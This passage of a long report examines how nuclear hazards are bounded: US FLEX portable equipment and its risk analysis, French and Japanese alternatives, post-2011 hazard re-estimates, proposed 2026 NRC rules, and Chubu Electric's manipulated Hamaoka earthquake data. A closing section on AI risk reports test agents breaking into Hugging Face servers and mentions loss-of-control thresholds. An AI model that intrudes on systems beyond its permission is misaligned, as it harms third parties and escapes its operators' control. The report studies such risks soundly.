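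Other errors could make the equipment look too reliable. NRC auditors who examined the industry's draft found no explicit definition of a failure, and noted that some generator starts had been counted as successes even though staff had used battery charging cables. The final version, *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish 2022), sets out criteria for classifying failures. But all the records still come from routine maintenance and testing, so they provide little evidence of how reliably a pump would work after a crew had dragged it through mud and attached it to a clogged intake.

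### How reliably people can use it

Cooper and Franklin (2020), in *Applying HRA to FLEX*, estimated the probability of human error in FLEX scenarios with an NRC method that divides a task into noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, doing it and coordinating between teams. Such a study can identify the steps most likely to go wrong, but no one could check its probabilities against experience because no American plant had gone through an extended blackout of this kind.

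The decision to declare an extended blackout is a good example. In the NRC's risk models, operators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing to declare one when they should. The NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* reports that later work on cases where the procedure left the decision to the operators' judgement gave estimates from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 60.

A drill can show that a crew knows the route and can move the trailer and lay the hose in time. Because the crew does not connect the equipment to a working plant, the drill does not test whether the generator will accept the load or whether the pump will deliver enough water against the pressure in the reactor. It also cannot reproduce the fear, injuries and radiation that workers faced in 2011, or the hydrogen explosion at unit 1 that damaged cables they had just laid.

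### The windstorm at Duane Arnold

Duane Arnold, a single boiling water reactor in Iowa, has come closer to needing FLEX than any other American plant. On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long-lived line of severe thunderstorms, crossed the Midwest. *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) reports that winds at the site exceeded 80 mph for more than 20 minutes, with peaks probably near 130 mph. The storm damaged all six of the plant's grid connections.

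Both emergency generators had started 14 minutes earlier, when the grid became unstable, and they supplied the plant for about 25 hours. That evening, debris clogged a strainer in the system that cooled one of them, reducing the flow from 1,100 to 800 gallons a minute. Operators opened a bypass within about 15 minutes. After the storm passed, the staff considered moving the FLEX equipment into position but decided against it, so the event did not test the equipment itself.

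Hunter calculated how likely core damage had been, given that the storm struck and the grid failed. The best estimate is 1 in 1,250, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The same calculation with different assumptions about FLEX gives these results:

| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, with portable equipment three times as likely to fail as installed equipment | 1 in 1,250 |
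| Portable equipment ten times as likely to fail | 1 in 830 |
| FLEX does not help when only the larger steam-driven pump is working | 1 in 590 |
| Human error five times as likely | 1 in 530 |
| No FLEX | 1 in 130 |

FLEX thus reduced the calculated risk by a factor of about ten. It still lowers the risk if the equipment is assumed to be much less reliable. An Idaho National Laboratory review of the industry's early data had found that portable generators were 3 to 10 times as likely to fail to start as installed ones, and portable pumps at least 8 times as likely. The result is more sensitive to human error than to equipment reliability, and for human error Hunter used placeholder values that the model's developers had judged reasonable. None of the alternative assumptions covers a storm that destroys the FLEX building, although this storm slightly damaged it.

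More than a third of the remaining risk came from a sequence in which both emergency generators and both steam-driven pumps fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. FLEX could not help in this sequence because no crew could set up portable equipment that fast.

The NRC then modelled a similar storm at eight other plants, assuming that the grid stayed down for 24 hours and that debris threatened the cooling water. FLEX reduced the added risk by a factor of 1.4 to 11.4. At the plant with the highest risk, about a quarter of the remaining risk came from a sequence in which clogged strainers stopped the emergency generators and the steam-driven pump then failed before crews could set up FLEX. The three plants with the lowest risk had the most fixed defences, such as an extra generator that needs no cooling water or a second source of water for the generators.

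Inspectors found no violations at Duane Arnold, but NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* describes the event as high in comparative risk. A plant could have a 1 in 1,250 chance of core damage in one afternoon even if it met every requirement and all its emergency systems worked.

### Where the bound returns

FLEX begins without assuming a hazard size, but its equipment has to be stored where it will survive the hazard. For earthquakes, the Nuclear Energy Institute lets operators keep it in a building that meets either the plant's seismic design basis or an ordinary American building standard. They may also keep it outdoors if nothing nearby could fall on it. For floods, they may store it above the level in the latest flood analysis, in a building that keeps the water out, or below that level if they would have time to move it. All of these options except outdoor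 storage rely on estimates of the hazard, like those that failed at Fukushima.

The 2012 guide exempts "dry" sites, those built above the design-basis flood, from its flood steps. Fukushima Daiichi would have counted as a dry site, so TEPCO could have followed the guide, stored its portable generators beside the reactors, and lost them to the same tsunami as the permanent ones.

The guide also assumes that the plant's batteries still work, and that its switchboards do too if they have the protection required by the plant's existing design. Both failed at several units of Fukushima Daiichi. The guide calls for operators to prepare to read instruments with a hand-held meter and control equipment without its normal power, but it does not require the same analysis and training for this as for the standard case. The standard case also assumes that every reactor is running, because outages take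 up less than a tenth of the time, but three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were in an outage at the time of the accident.

Plans must also allow for blocked or damaged access routes. An earthquake can liquefy wet soil under a road, and a tornado can cover the road with debris, so operators must check the route and protect the vehicles that will clear it. To reduce the risk from tornadoes, the guide suggests placing the two equipment stores on a north–south line. Tornadoes usually travel from the west or south-west, so a single one is unlikely to hit both.

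The guide uses a map to estimate wind hazard, and a plant must consider hurricanes or tornadoes if its site has at least a 1 in a million chance each year of wind above 130 mph. The guide excludes extreme straight-line winds on the grounds that they are unlikely to cause the loss of both power and cooling water. One plant's *FLEX Integrated Plan* (2013) accordingly marks high winds, snow and ice as not applicable.

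The Duane Arnold storm was mostly a straight-line windstorm. WeatherNation's *One Year Ago* (2021) includes a US weather agency account in which straight-line winds did damage similar to that of the 26 weak tornadoes the storm also produced. The storm cut the plant off from the grid for a day and partly blocked the cooling water for one generator. This was less severe than the loss of both AC power and cooling water that FLEX is designed to handle, but closer to it than operators would have expected from the guide. The guide's omission mattered little for storage there, because plants in Iowa have to consider tornadoes anyway.

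A rough formula shows how much depends on the equipment surviving. Let *s* be the chance that the event which disables the plant also destroys the portable equipment, its route or its connections. Let *h* be the chance that the equipment or crew fails for some other reason. FLEX then fails with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*

If *h* is 17%, as in the reliability example for a single reactor with a spare set, FLEX prevents 83% of the accidents when *s* is zero and about 41% when *s* is one half. When *s* is one, it prevents none, even with better pumps.

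American operators also had to choose storage sites for their FLEX equipment before they had new flood estimates, because the NRC had them recalculate flood hazards while they were preparing their FLEX plans. NRC staff noted that earlier reviews had sometimes found floods larger than the design basis. This schedule gave operators protection sooner, but they risked having to move the equipment later.

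Underestimating a hazard matters less for equipment on a trailer than for a reactor building, because the owner can move the trailer. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi could have kept a generator on the high ground behind the plant without agreement on the size of the design tsunami. The cables and connection points would have been harder to protect, because the cables must end inside the buildings that flood.

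### The critics and the industry's reply

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, has been the most persistent critic of FLEX. Its physicist Edwin Lyman objected that FLEX used commercial equipment without the quality controls that apply to a plant's safety systems, and that operators had to protect this equipment only against hazards the plant could already withstand. The group also complained that the industry had started buying equipment before the NRC had decided what to require, which made it harder for the regulator to demand more.

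The industry replied that plants keep all their existing safety systems and that FLEX adds another layer. It added that spare parts for commercial pumps are easy to find, and that a machine built to be towed over rough ground should survive an earthquake. Its main argument was that nobody can predict the damage from an event beyond the design basis, so movable equipment is more useful than a fixed system built for one scenario.

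Poor hardware quality seems to matter less than the critics feared, since the calculated risk at Duane Arnold rose by only 57% when Hunter assumed that portable equipment was ten times as likely to fail as installed equipment. The critics' concern about hazard size is better supported. The industry's argument for flexibility assumes that the equipment survives, but equipment stored to the design basis is least certain to survive the events for which operators bought it. Storing sets in several places helps more against a tornado, which is narrow, than against an earthquake or a flood that covers the whole site.

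### France: a hardened core and a rapid-response force

In 2012 France's nuclear safety authority ordered the national operator, Électricité de France (EDF), to give every reactor a "hardened core", a small set of permanent equipment able to prevent a large release of radioactivity in extreme conditions. It includes an extra diesel generator in its own reinforced building, an emergency water supply and a protected crisis centre. EDF had to design the core for an earthquake at least 50% stronger than the plant's existing design earthquake, and for one expected only once in 20,000 years.

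The French approach therefore also has a bound, but it is higher and applies only to a few systems. Strengthening one generator building costs far less than rebuilding a plant. The approach still leaves a cliff edge, because a larger earthquake could break the hardened core and the ordinary systems together.

EDF also created a rapid-response force of about 300 people, based at four of its plants. The force carries pumps, generators and fuel by lorry and helicopter, and aims to be at work at any French plant within 24 hours. The American centres mainly deliver equipment, while the French force also brings trained crews to relieve local staff who may be exhausted, injured or worried about their families.

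The force was ready years before the permanent equipment. The original deadline for the generators was the end of 2018, but the regulator granted an extension and EDF installed the last of them in early 2021. In the meantime, EDF put a small temporary generator at each reactor. Other parts of the hardened core will not be finished until the 2030s, because EDF is adding them during each reactor's ten-yearly safety review.

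### Japan: trucks first, then bunkers

On 30 March 2011, NISA told Japanese utilities to prepare for the loss of all power and cooling. Within weeks, the utilities had power trucks and fire engines at their plants. New standards in 2013 required two sets of the main mobile power and water equipment per reactor, plus spares, stored at least 100 m from the reactor buildings and in more than one place. Plants must also be able to manage for seven days without outside help, compared with one day in the United States.

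The 2013 standards also required a separate bunkered facility, with its own control room, pumps and power supply. Its official purpose is to keep a reactor under control after terrorists crash an aircraft into the plant, but it could also help after a natural disaster. Utilities have five years to build one after the regulator approves the detailed construction plans for the rest of the upgraded plant.

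Several utilities fell behind, and in 2019 the regulator refused to extend the deadline. Kyushu Electric had to shut down unit 1 of its Sendai plant in March 2020 and could restart it only after completing the facility that November. NISA had set no deadline for TEPCO's tsunami review and had let it slip for years.

### Comparing cost, speed and dependence on people

The costs below are approximate, and they cover different things.

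| | United States | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per reactor | About $40 million for all changes after the accident | About €170 million for the whole programme, roughly half of it already planned | More than 100 billion yen for the bunkered facility at Sendai |
| First equipment ready | 2012 | 2012 to 2013 | April 2011 |
| Main work finished | 2016 at most plants | Generators in 2021, the rest in the 2030s | From 2020, plant by plant |
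| Work in the first hours | Local staff tow and connect equipment | Local staff use the permanent generator until the force arrives | Local staff set up mobile equipment or move to the second control room |

The permanent French and Japanese systems address the main gap in the American calculations, the accident in which the steam-driven pumps fail before a crew can connect anything. They also require people to do fewer tasks, which reduces the opportunities for error. Portable equipment is better suited to a long emergency and to damage that nobody planned for, and an operator can obtain it within months.

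The break-even table for Fukushima Daiichi indicates roughly what each would have been worth there. At about 100 yen to the dollar, American-style measures for six reactors would have cost about 24 billion yen. Someone who gave the long-term evaluation only a 5% chance of being right could have justified spending 43 billion yen on a measure that prevented every accident, or about 21 billion on one that prevented half. FLEX would therefore have come close to breaking even for a sceptic even if it prevented only half. The French programme, at well over 100 billion yen for six reactors, would have been justified only if the evaluation had a chance nearer 15% of being right, even if the measures always worked. Japanese bunkers for six reactors would have cost more than 600 billion yen, too much to justify by the tsunami risk alone even if that chance were 50%.

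Speed would have mattered more than cost for TEPCO. It could have put a few generators and pumps on the high ground and installed sealed connection points at the reactors while JSCE was still deciding whether the tsunami was possible, much sooner than it could have built a seawall.

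## Redoing the estimates after 2011 and checking them

An operator with portable pumps still has to estimate hazards, because the pumps must be kept somewhere that stays dry. After 2011, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan had operators redo their estimates, and many of the new estimates were higher. The regulators differed in what they then required. At the Hamaoka plant in Japan, the operator rigged the new estimate, and the regulator approved it.

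### New figures for every American plant

On 12 March 2012, the day it issued the order behind FLEX, the NRC also wrote to the owners of all American power reactors, telling them to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites using the data and methods it would expect for a new plant. The letter relied on 10 CFR 50.54(f), a rule that lets the NRC demand information it needs to decide whether to change a licence. The owners had to submit the new figures, but these did not replace the design basis.

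Engineers calculated the flooding that could come from rivers, dam failures, storm surges, tsunamis and rain falling on the site itself. Bloomberg reviewed the correspondence in 2019 and found that at 54 of about 60 plants, at least one new flood estimate exceeded the design. The estimate for heavy rain did so at 53 plants, for rivers at 25 and for storm surge at 19.

Many of the individual findings were less alarming than those counts. Extreme rain may leave a few centimetres of water against a door for an hour or two, and a better seal can keep it out. The calculations also combined several severe assumptions, such as blocked drains. But flood damage can increase sharply once water reaches an opening (a "cliff edge"), so engineers have to compare each new water level with the height of the plant's lowest opening.

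For earthquakes, the owners could work with frequencies. Expert panels had built a logic tree of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. From the resulting hazard curves, engineers calculated a comparison level *S* for each plant:

*S* = *S*₄ × max[1, 0.6 (*S*₅/*S*₄)^0.8]

*S*₄ is the level of earthquake shaking exceeded once in 10,000 years on average, and *S*₅ is the level exceeded once in 100,000 years. *S* is *S*₄ times a multiplier that depends on the ratio of *S*₅ to *S*₄ and raises *S* at sites where the rarer shaking is much stronger. If *S*₄ is 200 gal and *S*₅ is 500 gal, the ratio is 2.5, the multiplier is about 1.25 and *S* is about 250 gal. The NRC compared *S* with each plant's design earthquake, and in 2015 it called for a full seismic risk analysis at about 20 sites.

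On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its design basis allowed for. Steel and concrete usually have some reserve strength, and inspectors found no significant damage to the safety systems. Both reactors were running again by the end of November.

Owners whose flood estimates rose took interim measures, then had to show that their permanent protection or their FLEX equipment could handle the larger flood. NRC staff reviewed the plants one by one and closed most of the reviews without ordering changes.

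### The vote of January 2019

In December 2016 NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule to make FLEX permanent. The draft also required owners to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards where these exceeded the design basis. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved the rule, 10 CFR 50.155, but removed that requirement by three votes to two.

The majority, Chairman Kristine Svinicki and Commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright, held that the NRC had not justified the wider requirement under its backfit test. The NRC could use the reviews already under way to identify any plant that needed more protection, then issue an order to that plant alone. This approach has some merit, because shallow water at a door and a dam failure upstream call for different responses. By then most owners had also checked their FLEX plans against the new figures at the NRC's request.

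Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran called the decision nonsensical because plants would have to prepare only for hazards calculated decades earlier, when engineers knew less about floods and earthquakes.

The draft rule would have required an owner to protect its equipment up to the newest figure, but the version approved in the vote keeps the old figure until the NRC shows that a particular plant needs a higher one. TEPCO had treated its 5.7 m estimate in much the same way. The American position was safer than TEPCO's in one respect, because the regulator had reviewed the new figures for every site. But an owner can drop a voluntary precaution more easily than a legal requirement, and the same dispute will return the next time a flood estimate is revised.

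### Sorting events by frequency

On 16 July 2026 the NRC published a proposal to define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events by how often the initiating event occurs. It is part of a much larger package that the chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The choice of design-basis events determines which equipment must meet the strictest standards, and the NRC wants to base it on "credible, realistic risks", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

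NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in August, describes three levels of treatment. For design-basis events, engineers would keep using traditional conservative methods. For beyond-design-basis events, they could assume realistic conditions and count on all equipment that the event does not disable, provided they examine the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects. Still rarer events would need no treatment unless another regulation requires it.

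The proposed definitions leave the numerical thresholds to the rule's accompanying guidance. In August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026, although Nieh had said in July that the commission might not review it until early 2027.

A frequency threshold works well for pipe breaks and pump failures, which engineers can count across many plants. But the estimated frequency of a large tsunami can depend mainly on how much weight an analyst gives to a disputed hypothesis. A method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water separates design-basis from beyond-design-basis events at 1 in 10,000 a year. The table applies that threshold to the tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, with the same assumptions as the earlier hazard curve.

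| Weight on the long-term evaluation | Frequency of the earthquake | Height exceeded once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,060 a year | 25 m |
| 20% | 1 in 2,650 a year | 20 m |
| 10% | 1 in 5,300 a year | 15 m |
| 6% | 1 in 8,800 a year | 10 m |
| 5% | 1 in 10,600 a year | None from this source |

No expert could justify choosing a weight of 6% over 5%, but that choice determines whether the design basis includes this earthquake. The applicant usually calculates the frequency, and has a financial interest in a lower result.

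An applicant can also move an event outside the design basis by splitting it into several events. With a weight of 10%, the earthquake occurs once in 5,300 years and is a design-basis event. If the applicant separates tsunamis below the typical run-up of 15.7 m from those above it, each group occurs once in 10,600 years and falls outside the design basis. Guidance can prevent this by applying the threshold to the exceedance frequency, so that both groups count together.

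If a tsunami fell in the middle category, engineers would still have to look for cliff edges, and a basement full of switchboards is an obvious one. In the method endorsed in 2020, that category extends down to a frequency of about 1 in 2 million a year. The long-term evaluation's tsunami would have stayed above that limit unless the evaluation was given a weight below about 0.03%. In practice, an applicant would have avoided the analysis only by leaving the source out altogether, as the JSCE method did.

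Two other parts of the July package affect how often hazard estimates are redone. A developer could hold an approved site indefinitely, but the NRC would treat the site's earthquake and flood data as settled for only 20 years unless the developer updated them. Renewed operating licences could last up to 40 years instead of 20. American renewal reviews focus on ageing equipment, so the longer term alone would remove few hazard checks.

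In September 2026 the NRC proposed a second package. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would match earthquake design requirements more closely to risk and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. Matching requirements to risk is reasonable for a small reactor that could release little radioactivity. The change for existing plants could matter more for hazard estimates, since it may affect how easily the NRC can act on a higher estimate.

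Neither the August slides nor gHale's summary of the September package lists a change to 10 CFR 50.155, but the July package could still affect it indirectly. The rule requires plants to protect FLEX equipment against hazards of design-basis size, so a smaller design-basis flood at a new plant would also mean less protection for the portable pumps. The July package would also let owners propose alternatives to the acceptance criteria in any Part 50 regulation if they show the same level of safety.

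### Europe's stress tests and the 10,000-year target

In March 2011 European leaders asked for "stress tests" of all the European Union's nuclear plants, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Operators had to consider increasingly severe earthquakes and floods and report the size at which the plant would lose an essential safety function. They also had to describe what would happen if the plant lost all its power and cooling water, whatever the cause. Much like NISA's 2006 flooding study, this method finds cliff edges without requiring anyone to agree on how often such events occur. National regulators reviewed the answers, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports in early 2012.

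The reviews relied heavily on the operators' existing analyses, so they were better at finding weak equipment than at finding hazards nobody had estimated. They did show that the existing estimates were uneven. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that 54 of the 145 reactors checked did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 62 did not meet those for flood risk. Some operators had planned only for events that recur much more often than once in 10,000 years. The Commission estimated that improvements across the EU would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion.

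In 2014 the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, whose members agree on common safety levels, set a target that natural events larger than the design basis should occur no more than once in 10,000 years on average. The regulators recognised that engineers often cannot calculate such a frequency with acceptable certainty, in which case the operator must choose an event and justify it as giving equivalent safety. The design basis must also exceed the worst historical events by a sufficient margin and include an earthquake with a ground acceleration of at least about 100 gal at the site.

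European practice therefore has a fallback for disputed frequencies, but "equivalent safety" leaves much room for argument. European law provides a more dependable safeguard by requiring a safety review of each plant at least every ten years that considers new knowledge about hazards. A similar review would have set a date by which TEPCO had to answer the long-term evaluation.

### Japan's new standards

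Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012, and the NRA's safety standards took effect in July 2013. Operators must now set a design-basis tsunami by considering earthquakes, landslides and volcanic collapses, alone and in combination. They must also consider large tsunamis in parts of the world with similar geology, so they can no longer exclude a source just because the local record shows no large tsunami from it. They must estimate how often a tsunami would exceed the chosen height, though the standards set no maximum frequency.

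Tsunami estimates rose steeply after 2011. Tohoku Electric now uses a design tsunami of 23.1 m at Onagawa, up from 13.6 m, and has built a 29 m seawall. At Tokai Daini, the design tsunami rose from 5.7 m to 17.1 m.

The NRA also gained the power to backfit, which NISA had lacked. It used that power in June 2019, after new work on old ash deposits showed that the volcano Daisen had once dropped much more ash than three Kansai Electric plants were designed for. Unlike TEPCO in 2008, the NRA did not wait for an academic society to settle the matter. It ordered Kansai Electric to revise the design basis but let the reactors keep running because no eruption appeared imminent.

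These standards depend on operators doing the calculations honestly. In 2020 the NRA found that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten borehole records in its application for unit 2 at Tsuruga. The NRA eventually refused to let the reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath it. The case at Hamaoka was harder to detect.

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake

The Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, above the expected source of a great Nankai Trough earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down in May 2011 at the government's request. Chubu applied to restart unit 4 in 2014 and unit 3 in 2015. To do so, it needed the NRA to accept a design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the reactors must withstand.

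Part of this work used the stochastic Green's function method. Engineers divide a fault into small patches, use random numbers to simulate a small earthquake on each, and add up the waves that reach the plant. A different set of random numbers gives a different wave from the same fault. In January 2019 Chubu Electric told the NRA that it dealt with this variation by generating 20 waves, averaging their response spectra, and using the wave whose spectrum was closest to the average. A response spectrum shows how strongly a wave shakes structures with different natural frequencies.

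Chubu Electric reported to the government on 31 March 2026 that it had actually used a different method. From about 2012 at the latest, its staff had many sets of 20 waves generated, then picked a set in which the wave closest to the average suited them.

In May 2018 the NRA asked Chubu Electric to make its assumptions more severe by including the A-17 fault, just west of the plant, and placing the top of the earthquake zone under the site less than 8 km deep. The company agreed to 5 km. With the new assumptions, its staff could no longer find a set that gave a suitable wave, so they pooled the waves from all the sets, for example 2,000 waves from 100 sets. They chose one that fitted under the existing design curve, then picked 19 others so that the chosen wave would be the closest to the average. For earthquakes on the plate boundary, where they expected even stronger shaking, they used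 this method from the start.

A simplified calculation shows how much freedom each method allowed. Suppose the true average is 1,000 gal and the waves scatter around it by a factor of 1.3, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| How the wave is chosen | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Closest to the average of one set of 20 | 940 to 1,060 gal |
| The lowest such wave from 100 sets | About 860 gal |
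| Any wave from a pool of 2,000, with 19 others picked to fit | 590 gal or less |

At 590 gal, the chosen wave is two standard deviations below the average. About 45 of the 2,000 waves are lower, so it is easy to find 19 others on either side of it. The real test left less freedom to choose waves because it compared whole spectra in three directions. The staff were also looking for waves that stayed near the design curve and did not need the lowest possible one.

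The company settled on a design-basis motion of 1,200 gal for this part of the site. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, notes that the strongest shaking Chubu Electric reported from A-17 was 1,115 gal, and guesses that the staff wanted to avoid going far above 1,200. Kamisawa writes for an anti-nuclear group, but the company's description of fitting waves under an existing curve also suggests this. Nobody has published what an honest selection would have given. In March 2026 Chubu Electric could not confirm how much its methods had affected the results.

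### How it passed review

Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric May Have Underestimated N-Plant Quake Risks* (2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved the 1,200 gal figure in September 2023. Reviewers who checked the documents would have found 20 waves, one of which really was closest to the average, and no sign of the discarded waves. The NRA did not rerun the calculations, and it did not use the contractor's original reports during the review.

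Chubu Electric's internal checks were no better. Its staff gave the contractor instructions in meetings and emails, without an approved specification. A handful of people reviewed the choice of waves and did not write down their reasons. From August 2018, colleagues in the same department repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe what the staff were doing, but nobody corrected the documents. Senior managers dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

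Delay was costly for the company, and its leaders had made an early restart a central target. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports an outside committee's finding that they harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review. The NRA's demand for harsher assumptions in 2018 was sound, and a regulator at Fukushima would have benefited from the same firmness. But the demand also made an honest calculation more likely to fail, and nobody was checking the step where the staff had the most discretion.

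### How it came out

The NRA learned of the fraud through a tip in February 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). It contacted Chubu Electric on 15 May. After the first meeting, the company's staff told its president that they could answer the questions on technical grounds. The NRA's secretariat later found that the company had gathered and rewritten data after the questioning began, affecting 69 of the 225 cases under investigation, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

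The questioning went on for more than five months. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October 2025, the NRA asked for the contractor's original reports. Less than four weeks later, staff told the company's compliance office that both methods could be identified from those reports. The president learned of this on 2 December, the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026. On 7 January, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data" and said the review would stop, according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026).

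In March, Chubu Electric could confirm from documents that its staff had picked among sets in 105 cases and fitted the other 19 waves in only three, although staff interviews put the number of fitted cases at about 80. The outside committee of lawyers reported in September that it had found misconduct, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee had too little material to judge the other 17.

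J-CAST News (2026) reports that the committee harshly criticised the company, but also criticised the NRA's review process and resisted the word "falsification", which puzzled the regulator. The committee found that some staff had developed their own theory to justify what they did. They may have sincerely believed that the regulator was asking for too much. If so, they could have argued this openly at a review meeting, where other experts could have responded.

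The consequences came quickly after the report:

- On 14 September the company announced that it would withdraw both restart applications, and that its president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, would resign. The committee had not linked either of them directly to the manipulation. Hayashi said that Chubu Electric would apply again after reforming itself.
- On 30 October the industry ministry began the procedure for ordering the company to improve its business, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産省、中部電力に業務改善命令へ 浜岡原発の地震動評価の不正で弁明の機会 期限は11月12日* (2026).
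- On 26 November the company submitted an improvement plan and disciplined seven former executives, as *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports. It asked Katsuno, who had been president during part of the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay.
- On 1 December Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. Xinhua, citing those reports, expected a penalty by the end of the year.

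### What a reviewer needs

The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), the group Kamisawa writes for, called in January for operators to submit primary data and make every step of a calculation traceable. In *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026), CNIC also describes the NRA's policy at the time as "trust, but verify". The NRA had no plan to recheck other companies, according to CNIC, because inspectors had seen no decline in their safety culture, but inspectors had also seen no decline at Chubu Electric before the tip.

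The contractor's original reports ended the deception, so reviewers should have the raw runs from the start, including those the company did not use. A reviewer who saw that the company had submitted 20 waves out of 2,000 would have asked at once how it chose them. Chubu Electric was also able to rewrite data years later. If contractors deposited each run with the regulator when they made it, the regulator could detect later changes.

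Companies should also have to commit to a selection rule before they see any results. Chubu Electric had a clear rule, but its staff could generate as many waves as they liked before applying it. The regulator could easily prevent this by choosing the random numbers itself after the company submits its fault model. The company would then have exactly 20 waves, with no others to choose from.

Independent recalculation is the more expensive safeguard, and the NRA has refused to do it. In parliament on 24 November 2026, the Communist member Kotaro Tatsumi cited the committee's report as showing that the staff had feared a cross-check by the regulator more than anything else, and that some of the misconduct would not have happened if they had expected one. Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering requiring important data to be traceable, but would not run its own calculations, according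 to the Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026). The NRA's position has a reasonable basis, since operators are responsible for safety and a regulator that redoes all their work may come to share that responsibility. Tatsumi's party opposes nuclear power, but his point about deterrence does not depend on that.

The NRA would need to redo only a random sample of the cases. If a fraction *f* of the cases is faulty, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one faulty case is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. At Hamaoka *f* was at least 208/225, so a single check would have had at least a 92% chance of selecting a faulty case. If only a tenth of the cases had been faulty, 22 checks would have had a 90% chance of including at least one.

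A recalculation also has to be able to reveal the fault. In the simplified example, a new set of 20 waves would average between about 940 and 1,060 gal. Chance could not explain a submitted average of 590. It could occasionally explain an average of 860, from the older method of picking among sets, in one case, but not the same shortfall in dozens of cases.

All of these checks start from the company's own list of faults. They would not have caught the earthquake missing from TEPCO's 2002 estimate, so a reviewer also needs to know which earthquake sources the company left out and why.

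## Setting bounds on the hazards of advanced AI

Companies that build advanced AI have a task much like TEPCO's. Before they train or release a system, they have to judge how much harm it could do and choose protection to match. These systems are large models trained on text and code, and companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Feared harms include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control. The worst of these have never happened, so nobody can set a design level from past events.

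### The nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature is about nuclear weapons, covering early attempts to control them, strategy between rival powers, and treaties and inspectorates that governments might copy. A newer group of studies draws lessons in safety regulation from nuclear power and from industries such as aviation and finance. These studies recommend risk thresholds set in advance, an outside regulator with deep technical knowledge, and systems for reporting incidents.

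Critics object that nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare, because inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI changes faster than any treaty. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but it makes the analogy hard to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. A comparison is more useful if it leads to a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong.

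*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing a design basis for AI. A regulator would set an acceptable level for each major risk, and a developer would have to show that its work stays below that level. TEPCO instead kept its low estimate until somebody proved a higher one. The paper cites the American requirement that a reactor design should lead to core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Its example limits for AI include a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock.

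These numbers are only illustrations, and they lack a unit. The nuclear figure is per reactor per year, but a risk of 1 in 100,000 could be per year, per model or per company. If it is per model, and ten companies each release four models a year, the total risk is 1 in 2,500 a year.

Hatz's review does not cover how engineers estimate the size of a flood. Comparing AI test results with sand deposits, or threat scenarios with fault models, therefore extends the analogy beyond the literature the review describes.

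### The record: tests and incidents

The record for AI consists of test results and incident reports. AI developers have an advantage over seismologists because they can run a model hundreds of thousands of times, while seismologists have to wait for earthquakes. By the rule used earlier for tsunami records, 300,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 run in 100,000. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because a million runs a day would produce up to ten failures a day.

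The calculation also requires test runs that resemble real use and are independent of one another. An incident in July 2026 shows how far both conditions can fail. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. A result from one setting can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in another.

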